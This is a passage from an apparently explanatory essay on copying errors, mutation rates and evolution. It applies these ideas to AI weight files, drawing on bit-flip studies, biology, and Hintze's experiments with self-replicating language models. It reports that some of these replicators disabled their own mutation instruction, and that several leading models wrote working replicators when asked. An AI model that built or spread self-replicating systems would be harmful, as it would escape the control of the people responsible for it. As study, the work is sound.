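|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.16 | 6 million |
| 256-bit hash, but one copy in a million skips the check | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 trillion |
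| 32-bit check on every copy | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 256-bit hash on every copy | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷⁸ | 7 × 10⁸³ |

Making a billion copies every second for a billion years would produce about 3 × 10²⁵ copies. If a 256-bit hash protected all of them, the chance of even one useful error would be less than 1 in 10⁵⁸. Each extra bit in the hash doubles the number of copies needed for the same chance of a useful error. Adding a bit requires almost no extra resources, whereas making twice as many copies takes twice as much hardware or time.

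Skipped checks are a more realistic source of errors. If one copy in a million goes unchecked, nearly all the errors come from those copies, and a longer hash makes no difference. Even then, a later check against the original's hash would stop the errors from spreading.

### What random bit flips do to language models

Whether verified copying loses anything valuable depends on f, the fraction of errors that are useful. The most direct evidence on f comes from engineers who flip random bits in language models to study the effects of hardware errors.

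Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number. In the common bfloat16 format, one bit stores the sign, eight store the exponent (the number's scale) and seven store the mantissa (its digits). Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, show that flipping one mantissa bit changes a number by at most half its value. Flipping the top exponent bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit at a time in three language models of 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights. They tested the models on 13 tasks, including science questions, mathematics and programming. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini averaged 65.5 percent accuracy without errors, 64.0 percent when one bit of a weight flipped as the model began reading the question, and 61.9 percent with two flips in the same weight.

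Most of the damage seems to come from one bit position. The researchers also flipped bits in activations, the temporary values a model computes as it runs. Flipping the top exponent bit cut Phi's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 84 to 63 percent, but flips in other positions left it above 80 percent. These models used float16, in which the top exponent bit is again one of 16. A 21-point loss from one bit in 16 averages 1.3 points per random flip, which matches the average loss the researchers measured on this task.

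Some flips have no effect because the model doesn't use the weight they change. Huang and colleagues also tested a larger version of Phi that activates only part of its network for each input, and flips in its weights did less harm.

Ko and colleagues flipped bits in both the weights and activations of two Llama models at a range of error rates, with 100 trials at each rate. Llama-3.1-8B did noticeably worse at 10⁻¹⁰ errors per bit, and at 10⁻⁹ it did no better than random guessing in any trial. When the researchers flipped only sign or mantissa bits in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, its accuracy hardly changed at error rates below 10⁻⁵.

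When they flipped only the top exponent bit, an average of 1.5 flips per trial ruined the smaller model in 10 of 100 trials, and an average of 0.15 ruined it in one. Both results imply that about 7 percent of such flips ruin the model. However, this model has about 1 billion weights and 156 billion activations, so more than 99 percent of the flips were in activations, which are not part of the file and so are not copied. The proportion may be quite different for weights.

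In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped bits only in the weights, which makes their experiment closer to a copying error. They tested models of up to 8 billion weights on mathematics and programming, at error rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ per bit. At the lowest rates, the corrupted answers were mostly fluent but contained faulty reasoning. At higher rates, the models began to mix languages or stop too early, and eventually produced meaningless text.

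In the programming tests, the corrupted answers were all meaningless once the error rate passed 10⁻⁹. In a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, that rate would flip about 130 bits, including about eight top exponent bits. Some larger models deteriorated at lower error rates than smaller ones, as expected if the number of errors per copy matters, but Wen and colleagues caution that size alone does not determine robustness.

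Weights stored as 8-bit integers have no exponent and tolerate far more errors. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped 3 bits in every 10,000, or about 200,000 per trial, in the main weights of OPT-125M, a small language model. In most of the 500 trials the model performed almost normally. In 26 trials its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose above 100, the researchers' threshold for collapse. In representative cases, they found single flips that could cause a collapse.

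None of these studies looked for improvements. Huang and colleagues measured a few tiny gains, such as from 82.82 to 82.87 percent on one task, but they attribute fluctuations of this size to noise in how they extract the models' answers. A typical flip slightly changes one weight among billions, so finding out whether it helps would take far more questions than these tests contain.

Even if many flips were slightly useful, selection could produce little adaptation from them. If half of all errors raised fitness by one part in a billion, each such error would have about two chances in a billion of spreading. At 0.16 errors per copy, one would spread about every 6 billion copies, and a 1 percent gain in fitness would take about 60 quadrillion copies.

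### Whether random changes can improve a model

Random changes to all the weights at once are more promising. Gan and Isola (*Neural Thickets*, 2026) added a little random noise to every weight of language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and measured how often the altered models did better on a task. This proportion rose with model size, and on some tasks most of the altered models beat the original. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt performance on others, so the proportion of useful changes depends on whether selection rewards one skill or general ability.

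Part of the gain was superficial. In their main method, Gan and Isola made up to 5,000 altered models, kept the best 50 or so and combined their answers by vote. On a set of school mathematics problems, 19 percentage points of the accuracy came from putting correct answers in the required format, and 12.3 came from problems the original model had got wrong. Selection would favour either kind of change if it led people to make more copies.

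Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without changing any weights. They gave each version of a model a fixed random bias towards some words or word fragments and against others, selected the best versions and let them vote. On a set of harder mathematics problems, this raised OLMo-3-7B's accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, while altering the weights raised it to 74.7 percent. They conclude that varied outputs, selection and voting can explain the gains, but they do not rule out that small changes to the weights can be useful.

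A single weight file cannot pass on a trait that depends on a vote among 50 models. In Gan and Isola's tests, the best single altered model was much less effective than the group. To get most of the group's gain into one file, they used directed variation, training a model on the group's answers.

There is some evidence that small changes help by bringing out abilities a model already has. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained one list of numbers for each layer of a model and added the same lists to the model's internal values for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, average accuracy rose from 62.0 to 74.6 percent. A standard method that trains more than a hundred times as many numbers did no better. Gröger and colleagues found these changes by training, so their results do not show how often a random change would help. But if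 their explanation is right, random changes may quickly reveal existing abilities and still be a poor way to build new ones.

Copying errors could not easily reproduce the noise that Gan and Isola added. At 0.16 errors per copy, a file with a trillion weights would need about six trillion successive copies to average one error per weight. If each weight has 16 bits, the first error in a top exponent bit would come after only about 100 copies.

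A program can still add random changes deliberately. Each change is undirected because the program generates it at random. A computer can then save the best result as a new file, compute its hash and copy it without error. Verified copying therefore ends undirected adaptation only in lineages where copying errors are the sole source of random change.

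## Whether selection drives the copying error rate to zero

Copying accuracy can be inherited. A cell, for example, inherits the genes for its copying and repair enzymes, and different versions of those genes produce different error rates, so selection can change the error rate. Selection usually favours replicators that make fewer errors, because most errors that have any effect are harmful. A population might therefore lose the variation it needs for further adaptation, even if nobody designed it to copy perfectly.

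### The advantage of accurate copying

An asexual population at mutation–selection balance has a mean fitness of e^(−U), where U counts only harmful errors per copy. Suppose a few members copy more accurately and make only U′ harmful errors. Once their descendants have reached a balance of their own, their mean fitness is e^(−U′), so in each generation they outgrow the rest by a factor of

e^(−U′) / e^(−U) = e^(U − U′)

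Halving U from 0.1 to 0.05 gives an advantage of about 5 percent per generation, and reducing it to zero gives about 10.5 percent. Accurate copiers gain this advantage only because fewer of their offspring carry new harmful mutations, so it takes time to build up. But an accurate copier that starts with many harmful mutations passes them all on, and may lose to a less accurate one that started with fewer.

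Selection can favor lower copying error rates, a result population geneticists call the *reduction principle*. Heinrich-Mora and Feldman (2025), in *Evolution under Stochastic Transmission*, derive it for a gene with a working version and a damaged one, where copying turns the first into the second with probability u. At equilibrium, mean fitness is 1 − u. If a rare lineage has error rate u₂ in a population with error rate u₁, then without recombination its undamaged members multiply by (1 − u₂)/(1 − u₁) per generation. This factor exceeds 1 whenever u₂ < u₁, so the lineage spreads. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* points out that the only rate no competitor can beat is therefore the lowest possible one, typically zero. This holds for large populations at equilibrium in a constant environment.

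Recombination weakens the advantage of genes for accurate copying, because it separates them from the undamaged genes they have preserved. *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate* (Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which a gene that lowered the error rate was 6.4 times as likely to take over an asexual population as a sexual one. A computer copies a weight file whole, so lineages of weight files are asexual in this sense and get the full advantage.

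The principle can fail if the error rate fluctuates from one generation to the next, because rare but massive failures can harm a lineage more than frequent small ones. Suppose a population has a constant error rate of 0.1, while a rare lineage copies perfectly in nine generations out of ten and has a rate of 0.9 in the tenth. The rare lineage has a lower average rate, 0.09. But after ten generations, only 10 percent of its lines of descent are free of errors, compared with 35 percent in the rest of the population, so it declines.

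### Why organisms still make errors

In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced mutation rates to zero. Biologists now have two main answers. One is that more accurate copying takes more time and energy. The other, called the drift barrier, is that once the mutation rate is low enough, lowering it further gives too small an advantage for selection to overcome random genetic drift.

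Accurate copying may take time and energy that an organism could otherwise use for growth. If each further reduction in errors slows growth more than the last, selection should stop lowering the error rate once a further reduction would do as much harm as good. Lafond and colleagues find good evidence of this trade-off only in RNA viruses. In HIV-1, for example, versions of the copying enzyme that make fewer errors also work more slowly. The evidence from other organisms is only suggestive. *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* describes a strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that mutates less but cannot reach the usual population density under crowded conditions.

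The geneticist Michael Lynch proposed the *drift barrier*, a limit on copying accuracy that applies even if greater accuracy has no drawbacks. As U falls, there are fewer errors left to prevent, so each further improvement brings a smaller gain. Selection can favor an improvement only if the gain is larger than roughly 1/Nₑ, where Nₑ is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealized population with the same amount of genetic drift. Below that level, chance determines which variants spread.

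In an asexual population with an effective size of one million, selection can barely favour a mutation whose advantage is one in a million. If U, the average number of new harmful mutations per genome per generation, is 0.1, a mutation that prevents a tenth of them has an advantage of 0.01, which is 10,000 times that minimum. If U is 0.00001, the same mutation has an advantage of only one in a million. Meanwhile, new mutations probably damage the copying machinery more often than they improve it, which pushes the error rate up. The error rate settles where this upward pressure balances selection for more accurate copying.

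If this is right, larger populations should have lower error rates. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) reports this pattern across many species. It also finds lower rates per base in species with more coding DNA, where there is more for an error to damage. Humans have about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ errors per base per generation, while the single-celled *Tetrahymena* has 7.6 × 10⁻¹². According to *A narrow range of transcript-error rates across the Tree of Life*, nobody has yet found a cellular trait that selection has pushed to its physical limit.

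However, the correlation may have other causes. Lafond and colleagues describe a study of 55 vertebrate species that found the expected relationship, and a later analysis by Weinstein and Roy in which generation time explained it and population size had no independent effect. *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* notes that humans have one of the lowest error rates per division of the cells that produce eggs and sperm, despite their small effective population.

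*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* (Liu and Zhang, 2021) more directly challenges the idea that selection pushes the error rate as low as it can. Liu and Zhang let 96 lines of yeast accumulate mutations for about 1,500 generations with almost no selection. If selection had already minimized the error rate, random mutations should nearly always have raised it. Of the 44 lines they could compare with the original strain, 19 had a significantly higher rate, but 13 had a significantly lower one. In ten of those 13, the rate had fallen by at least half.

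They also estimated the drift barrier for several species and compared it with the measured number of errors per copy in the part of the genome where errors matter.

| Species | Estimated drift barrier | Measured errors per copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 0.0000004 | 0.00083 | about 2,100 |
| Baker's yeast | 0.0000005 | 0.0017 | about 3,400 |
| Fruit fly | 0.0015 | 0.19 | about 130 |
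| Mouse | 0.015 | 0.70 | about 47 |
| Human | 0.15 | 2.9 | about 19 |

The estimates depend on several uncertain assumptions, but the errors would have to be very large to account for these gaps. Liu and Zhang conclude that some form of selection keeps error rates up, and they think a rate that stays high is more likely explained by the disadvantages of copying more accurately. Consistent with this, deleting one gene they identified cut yeast's mutation rate by 42 percent but also slowed growth under similar conditions. The drift barrier probably sets a lower limit, but many species may never reach it.

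### Whether files have the same limits

A hash check also takes time, between about 0.05 and 7 percent of the computing time in the Pegasus measurements. By the formula above, a check gives a net advantage if the number of harmful errors it prevents per copy is greater than the fraction of time it takes. For the 2-terabyte weight file with 0.16 errors per unchecked copy, removing the errors gives an advantage of about 17 percent if all of them are harmful, which outweighs even a 7 percent increase in computing time.

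If only one bit in a hundred matters, U is 0.0016. A check that takes 0.05 percent of computing time is still worthwhile, but one that takes 7 percent is not. Selection for copying speed alone could then favour replicators that skip the check. This would matter mainly for replicators that do little besides copy themselves, such as computer worms. An AI model that people copy because it is useful spends most of its computing time on other work, so 0.05 percent is the better guide.

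Copying probably takes organisms more resources as their error rate approaches zero, and this stops them from reaching it. Digital copying can use a longer hash to catch more errors with almost no extra resources.

The drift barrier has little effect on files because a hash check removes practically all copying errors in one step, so selection acts on the whole of U at once. Organisms improve their copying in small steps, which selection favors more weakly as the error rate falls. When U is 0.16, the advantage of the hash check is large enough for selection to overcome drift in any population with an effective size above about six. If one replicator in a million had the check, its descendants would make up half the population after about 86 generations.

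Selection does eventually stop reducing the error rate, but at a much lower level. With a 32-bit check on every piece of the file, about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per copy go undetected, so selection could favour a longer check only in a population of more than about 25 billion. However, copying with so few errors already produces almost no variation.

Selection can change an error rate only if lineages differ in that rate and pass the difference on. Ordinary weight files do not differ in this way, because the computer's copying program treats every file the same. Engineers brought their error rate close to zero, which required no competition among models. Selection on the error rate becomes relevant if a replicator carries its own copying instructions, as Hintze's language models do.

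Once copying is perfect, selection also cannot easily raise the error rate again. A population of organisms always contains some mutants with damaged repair genes, and these can spread if conditions start to favour more mutation. Perfect copying produces no such mutants, so the error rate can rise only through something other than copying, such as a hardware fault, a change made by an engineer or a new version of the copying program.

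### Digital organisms that mutate too little

A low error rate reduces damage immediately, but the useful mutations it prevents might not have appeared for many generations. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) tested how selection resolves this conflict using Avida, a system of self-copying computer programs like the digital organisms in the survival-of-the-flattest experiment.

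Each population had 3,600 programs of 100 instructions. A program's speed doubled with each logic function it evolved from a list of 77, so it could always improve further. The researchers first fixed the mutation rate at one of 15 values, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per copy, and let the populations evolve for about 15,000 generations. Final fitness was highest at about 4.6 mutations per copy. This count includes harmless mutations, which is why the programs could tolerate such a high rate.

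They then let each program inherit its own mutation rate, with small random changes. Populations that started at 0.001 mutations per copy never came within a factor of 100 of the best rate. Those that started at 10 fell past the best rate and kept falling. Final fitness in populations with the best fixed rate was equivalent to about 48 doublings of the ancestor's, compared with only about 15 doublings where the rate evolved from the high starting value and 4 where it evolved from the low one.

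When programs with the best long-term mutation rate competed directly against otherwise identical programs that never mutated, the non-mutating programs won all 50 contests, each in fewer than 40 generations. The winners could not adapt any further, but they drove their competitors extinct before that mattered.

Clune and colleagues suspected that the result depended on the fitness landscape, so they built simpler ones. Populations evolved close to the best mutation rate when every step towards a fitter type was an improvement, or when only a narrow valley of less fit types lay in between. With wider valleys, the evolved rate was orders of magnitude too low. A useful mutant then takes longer to appear, which gives programs with fewer mutations more time to take over.

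In one landscape with a wide valley, the best rate was 0.24 mutations per copy. Programs with a rate of 0.06 took over in only 24 of 250 contests against programs with the best rate. They never took over when the researchers started one of the best-rate programs on the far side of the valley, which removed the wait for a useful mutant. A chance of roughly one in ten is small for a single contest, but a long-lived population goes through many. Each reduction in the mutation rate also makes the next one easier, because it lengthens the wait for the next useful mutant.

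Selection sometimes raises mutation rates. If a mutation that damages DNA repair produces a beneficial mutation in the same genome, the two spread together. This probably explains why 6 of 12 *E. coli* populations evolved higher mutation rates in a 50,000-generation experiment. Those six adapted faster than the others. The mutation rate can later fall. Lafond and colleagues describe one population whose rate rose 150-fold after about 25,000 generations. Within another 10,000 generations or so, two mutations had each halved it.

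A changing environment can have a similar effect. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes simulations by Earl and Deem in which proteins evolved larger mutations when their environment changed faster or more drastically. Gerrish and colleagues predicted that mutation rates in asexual populations could keep rising until the population collapses. Clune and colleagues reply that this prediction seems to assume a smooth fitness landscape, where useful mutants are always close by.

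These cases show that a population that already makes some copying errors may evolve a higher error rate. None of them begins with perfect copying, because the first step is always a copying error that damages the copying machinery.

### Language models that evolved better copying

Hintze's experiments test the same ideas on language models. In the first set, as in the earlier example, each replicator inherits the text of a program that trains a small model to reproduce that text. The earlier replicator copied itself too accurately to leave much room for improvement, so Hintze started a new population from a deliberately poor copier. Only about 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies.

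The population held up to 100 replicators, each with the same computing budget. Training used part of the budget, and each offspring took a fixed amount from what remained. The next generation was a random sample of all the offspring, including those too damaged to reproduce. A replicator could therefore succeed by using less computation for training, which left more for offspring, or by copying more accurately, which made more of its offspring viable.

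For a few generations the population was close to collapse, and at its lowest point only 7 of the 100 replicators could reproduce. Then two mutations spread, both of which disabled some of the inherited settings that control training. The first made the model slightly larger, the second made it learn faster, and both greatly increased the share of exact copies. After 16 generations, 92 percent of copies were exact, and all 88 viable replicators carried both mutations.

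If errors were independent, these percentages would correspond to a fall in U from about 2.9 to about 0.08. Errors in generated text often come in bursts, so these figures are only a rough indication of how strong the selection was. A perfect copier would still have an advantage, because 8 percent of copies remain faulty. However, these models sample each character from learned probabilities, so their errors can become very rare but not impossible.

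An earlier run shows that this happens only if selection depends on the number of working offspring. Hintze chose parents purely by how few resources they used to replicate. A mutant that barely trained its model soon accounted for 99 of the 100 parents. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out one generation later. This is an extreme form of the cost of fidelity, in which accurate copying used more resources without improving a parent's chance of being selected.

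### What changed in three long lineages

Populations were too expensive to run for hundreds of generations, so Hintze also followed three single lineages. At each step, several offspring competed and the best one replaced its parent, even if the parent was better. Each lineage carried extra content in its inherited text, and Hintze tested what happened to that content under different kinds of selection.

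One lineage carried a short story that the program copied but never used. Selection rewarded only copying accurately and with few resources, and the resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. Over 300 steps the story shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282, lost its title and drifted steadily from its original meaning. These changes were not entirely random, because a shorter text took fewer resources to copy.

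The second lineage carried 100 facts, and its model learned to answer questions about them. Selection again did not depend on this content. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines had changed, and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly.

The third carried a table of 64 entries that controlled a player in a simple game. The player had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, but it had a blind spot and could reliably tell them apart only by remembering what it had seen earlier. Selection rewarded only the game score. This lineage deliberately changed about 4 of the 64 entries in each offspring but copied the rest of its text accurately. On average, 16 of 20 offspring were identical to their parent outside the table.

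The lineage began at 47.5 percent, no better than random play. After 8 steps it had passed 77.5 percent, the best score possible without memory, and after 107 steps it played perfectly. An ordinary program that mutated the table directly improved at about the same rate, so the language model had little effect on adaptation. The mutation rate could be high without causing a breakdown because the errors were kept away from the copying instructions.

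The copying instructions could still decay slowly. Selection depended only on the game score, so a mutation that doubled the resources needed for copying stayed in the lineage. Near the end, the part of the program that varied the table also mutated and could no longer produce three of the twelve possible entries. Each of these results comes from a single lineage, so they show what can happen but not how often.

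### Inheriting the weights

In the last of these experiments, offspring inherited their parent's weights directly. The weights made the model write a program that copied the weights, changed a few at random and saved the result. The program also contained the table for the block game. Each population had 100 members, and handling one more of the game's 80 trials correctly raised a member's fitness by 20 percent.

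Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The model had 10,761 weights, so the highest rate changed about one weight per copy and the lowest changed about one weight every 31 copies. The runs had three outcomes.

- *Meltdown*: the share of members that could still reproduce fell over time, and it fell faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out. About 70 percent of the text was program code, so a change in the weights that altered the text was more likely to break the code than to improve the table.
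- *Stalling*: at every rate, the viable members improved on the starting score of 50 percent, but on average they reached only 57 to 60 percent. No population came close to perfect play.
- *Freezing*: twelve populations at the highest rate stopped mutating altogether. In each of them, the weights had changed so that the program treated its own mutation instruction as a comment and skipped it. From then on, every copy was exact.

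All twelve frozen populations independently acquired the same two-character change. The formula for the advantage of accurate copying helps explain why this happened at the highest mutation rate. A replicator that stopped mutating at that rate avoided up to one harmful change per copy, which could nearly triple its long-term growth relative to the others. At the lowest rate, it would have gained at most about 3 percent, not far above the 1 percent needed for selection to have an effect in a population of 100. The change also had fewer chances to arise at that rate.

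A further test gave every exact copy a fitness of zero, so that freezing gave no advantage. All 80 populations in this test, 20 at each mutation rate, died out. At the lowest rate, about 97 percent of copies are exact, so nearly all offspring had zero fitness. At the highest rate, about two-thirds of offspring differed from their parent, but harmful changes accumulated as before, since penalizing exact copies did not make any more of the variation useful.

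Hintze concludes that a lineage of self-copying models is unlikely to evolve in this way, because selection lowers the mutation rate while adaptation needs enough mutation to continue. Whether a better design could avoid this conflict remains open. One possibility is to confine variation to the part under selection, as the block-game lineage did, but that lineage passed on a text and retrained its model at every step.

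### The case for keeping some mutation

One argument against a zero error rate is that conflict and cooperation among the parts of a replicator keep some mutation going even where near-perfect copying is possible. What benefits a part may not benefit the whole, and each part gains if the others can change in ways that help it. If any errors remain, their rate should rise over time towards a level that benefits most of the parts.

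Genomes provide some support for this. Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to new positions in the genome, causing mutations. Cells have several mechanisms for silencing them, but the elements persist because they can spread within a genome even when they harm the organism.

The argument depends on a small error rate that can grow, but an error-correcting code with enough extra bits can make errors so rare that none is likely to occur in any realistic period. The parts of a weight file also cannot compete during copying, because the check rejects any file in which one part has spread at the expense of another. The argument may apply better to groups of AI systems that can alter one another, but those changes are not copying errors.

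Another argument is that populations that mutate more may adapt faster and outlast those that have stopped mutating. Populations that have stopped would be at a disadvantage if their environment changed, but this matters only if some mutating populations survive until then. High mutation rates also carry a risk of extinction. Lafond and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2 of 12 yeast populations with raised mutation rates went extinct within 2,900 generations. Selection within a population also usually works faster than selection among populations, as the 50 contests in Avida showed.

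### How far the results apply to large models

Hintze's evolving replicators had between about 10,000 and about a million weights, whereas leading AI models have many billions. Only some of the results depend on size.

Selection should still favor exact copying. This requires only that harmful errors outnumber useful ones and that lineages can differ in copying accuracy, and neither condition depends on the number of weights.

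The rates of meltdown and the scores at which populations stalled probably do not apply to large models. In the inherited-weights experiment, a tiny network had to reproduce a program of about 2,000 characters, in which most changes were fatal. A large model's weights usually don't have to do this, because a separate program copies the file. Random changes to the weights would then affect how well the model works but not whether it can be copied. Some might even improve it, as in Gan and Isola's experiments.

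A separate program that added random changes to a large model might therefore produce more adaptation than Hintze observed. It would also prevent the kind of freezing that occurred in the twelve populations, which could switch off mutation because their own weights produced the instruction for it. No change to the weights can disable an instruction in a separate program, unless the model can edit that program.

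The computation required is a more practical obstacle. Evolving 100 populations for thousands of generations is feasible with 10,000 weights but hardly feasible with a hundred billion. Rebuilding a large model by using it to train its offspring also takes a lot of computation, and it loses much of what the parent had learned. Hintze therefore judges that large, capable models are not heading toward this kind of evolution.

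Large models can design small replicators, though. When Hintze gave nine leading models a description of the environment, five wrote a replicator whose offspring also replicated, as did two smaller models of about 30 billion weights. Hintze considers tiny replicators the more immediate concern, because they require few enough resources to evolve today and selection could adapt them to a narrow harmful task. Their evolution, too, would slow as their copying improved, unless their designers kept a source of variation that selection could not eliminate.

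## Inherited change that does not come from copying errors

A hash check shows only that a copy contains the same stored information as the original. Replicators can also pass on traits through the machinery that builds their offspring, and an AI model can have descendants made without copying its file. Changes can therefore accumulate in a lineage even when every file copy is exact.

### Construction faults that bypass the instructions

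Physical replicators are the simplest case. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix that a construction error in a robot arm might cause the arms it builds to have the same error, even though the blueprint has not changed. Yudkowsky compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. A lever arm might have a defect that does not break it but reliably produces the same defect in every lever arm it helps to build. A checksum of the instructions would not detect this defect, because it is inherited without appearing in them. Nobody has yet built a replicator of this kind, so Yudkowsky raises the problem as something designers should check for.

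In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) proposes that accumulated construction faults could explain why no alien probes seem to have reached the solar system. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that lands on a moon or asteroid, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on to other stars. Kowald compares it to a ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Ribosomes are partly protein, so faulty ribosomes may build even faultier ones. In models from the 1970s, the error rate settles at a steady level if ribosomes are accurate enough, but otherwise rises until protein production collapses. Biologists call this collapse an error catastrophe too, but it affects the cell's machinery, while Eigen's affects the genetic sequence.

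In Kowald's model, each generation of probes works 95 percent as well as the one before. After n generations, a probe's level of function is S = 0.95ⁿ, and it takes 425/(S − 0.1) years to copy itself. This time is 500 years in the first generation and grows as S falls. Copying stops when S reaches 0.1, after ln(0.1)/ln(0.95), or about 45, generations.

If stars are five light years apart and probes travel at 1 percent of the speed of light, each journey takes another 500 years. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000, and they never get beyond 225 light years. Kowald stresses that this can happen "without a single bit being changed" in the probes' computers.

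Kowald considers the objection that better quality control would prevent the failure. Living cells avoid this failure, so a well-designed probe presumably could too. The model cannot represent such a probe, because it predicts eventual failure for any loss, however small. Even with a loss of 0.1 percent per generation, copying would stop after about 2,300 generations.

Kowald replies that the builders would have no reason to make a probe that accurate. Quality checks take time and extra hardware, and builders who live for a few thousand years at most would prefer quick results from nearby stars. This explains why some builders might accept eventual failure, but it explains the absence of probes only if every civilization that builds them makes the same choice.

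The model also leaves out selection. It treats all probes in a generation as equally worn, but some would probably lose less than 5 percent, copy themselves sooner and leave more offspring. The losses compound only because each probe's tools set the standard for the next probe's. If a probe instead measured every new part against the dimensions in its blueprint and rejected bad ones, much as a computer checks a file against the original's hash, faults would not build up. The measuring instruments would also have to stay accurate, perhaps by relying on a natural standard such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom.

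### How AI models descend from one another

The computer that runs an AI model does not build the next computer, so construction faults matter less for weight files. Most inherited change comes from methods developers use on purpose. These methods do not have to alter the parent's file, so the original survives as long as someone keeps it.

| Route | What the descendant receives | What it may lose | Whether the change is directed |
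|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The parent's weights, adjusted by more training | Abilities that the new training neglects | Yes, towards the new training goal |
| Quantization | The parent's weights, rounded to fewer bits | Small differences between weights | Only towards a smaller file |
| Merging | A combination of several parents' weights | Abilities on which the parents conflict | Yes, through the choice of parents and method |
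| Training on outputs | Behaviour that the parent's outputs reflect | Whatever is rare or missing in the sample | Partly, since some traits come along unintended |
| Design by an AI system | Whatever the designer includes | Whatever the designer leaves out | Yes, towards the designer's target |

*Fine-tuning* starts from an exact copy of the parent's weights and continues training on new data. Each adjustment reduces the model's error on that data, so the change is directed, although it may have side effects. In a common method called LoRA, developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra numbers to add to them. Removing these numbers restores the parent exactly, so a model can acquire a trait this way and later lose it completely.

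Hintze suggests that a model could also copy its weights and fine-tune the copy on a body of text that is itself inherited and varied. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification", after the old theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives, but does not test it.

*Quantization* rounds each weight so that it takes up fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the 2-terabyte file from the earlier example to about half a terabyte, and each weight would then have only 16 possible values instead of 65,536. Nobody can recover the lost detail from the smaller file alone. But rounding the weights again to the same 16 values changes nothing, so the loss does not grow with each generation. The smaller file has its own hash, and a computer can copy it as exactly as any other file.

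*Merging* combines the weights of several trained models, usually by averaging them, and is roughly the AI equivalent of recombination in organisms. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, merged language models specialized in different tasks and found that the merged model outperformed every parent in repeated runs. Biologists call this the Fisher–Muller effect, in which recombination brings together useful changes that arose in separate lineages.

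The benefit of having several parents depends on how they are combined, and it disappeared when Gilestro trained a child on the average of its parents' outputs. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised the same problem against Darwin's theory in the nineteenth century. If offspring are averages of their parents, each cross with an ordinary partner halves a rare advantage, and less than a thousandth of it is left after ten crosses.

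Model lineages could no longer be merged once they had learned conflicting conventions, but they could still be merged if they had only drifted apart. In a population that Gilestro followed for six generations, merging a model with its own saved ancestor worked better in every run than merging it with a contemporary.

### Inheritance in public model families

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. They traced which models developers had derived from which, then compared the descriptions, rather than the weights, of parents, children and siblings. These descriptions included labels for licence, language and task.

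Random changes should make siblings less alike than parent and child. Suppose each label has a 10 percent chance of changing in each child. A child then shares 90 percent of its labels with its parent, but two siblings share only about 81 percent, because either may have changed. Among fine-tuned models, however, Laufer and colleagues found that siblings were more alike, on average, than parent and child.

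Siblings can resemble each other more than their parent if children tend to change in the same way. If a parent lists ten languages and a restrictive licence, and two of its children list only English and a permissive licence, the children match each other on both labels and their parent on neither. In the data, licences differed in 15 percent of parent–child pairs and tasks in 23 percent, and most changes ran in one direction. Laufer and colleagues could arrange the 20 most common licences in an order that 84 percent of licence changes followed, whereas random changes would follow a given order only about half the time.

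The study calls these changes "directed" because they mostly run one way, but that does not show that anyone intended them. Developers who use the same software may end up with the same labels without choosing them, and about 30 percent of derived models have descriptions containing phrases such as "automatically generated". The labels also reveal little about what a model can do, so the study is better evidence of how developers adapt models than of which abilities the models lose.

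In the repository's family trees, merged models were rare, and quantized models were much less likely than fine-tuned ones to have descendants, so whatever is lost in quantization is usually not passed on. One IBM model had 18 children, 5 fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, and both were fine-tuned.

### Model collapse

Developers can also train a new model on text or images that an older one produced. The new model need not receive any of the older model's weights, and it learns only from the sample. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that models get worse when this is repeated over several generations, an effect known as *model collapse*. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events disappear from the models' outputs and their behaviour narrows.

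Gilestro explains the process with a simple model in which knowledge is a list of items, each with a probability. The parent produces n samples, and each item's share of those samples becomes its probability in the child. An item missing from the samples gets a probability of zero and cannot reappear. If an item has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the parent produces 1,000 samples, it has a 37 percent chance of disappearing in a single generation.

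This is the same mathematics as the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of genetic drift. With n samples per generation, diversity, the chance that two randomly chosen items differ, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each generation. With 200 samples, half of it is gone after about 138 generations.

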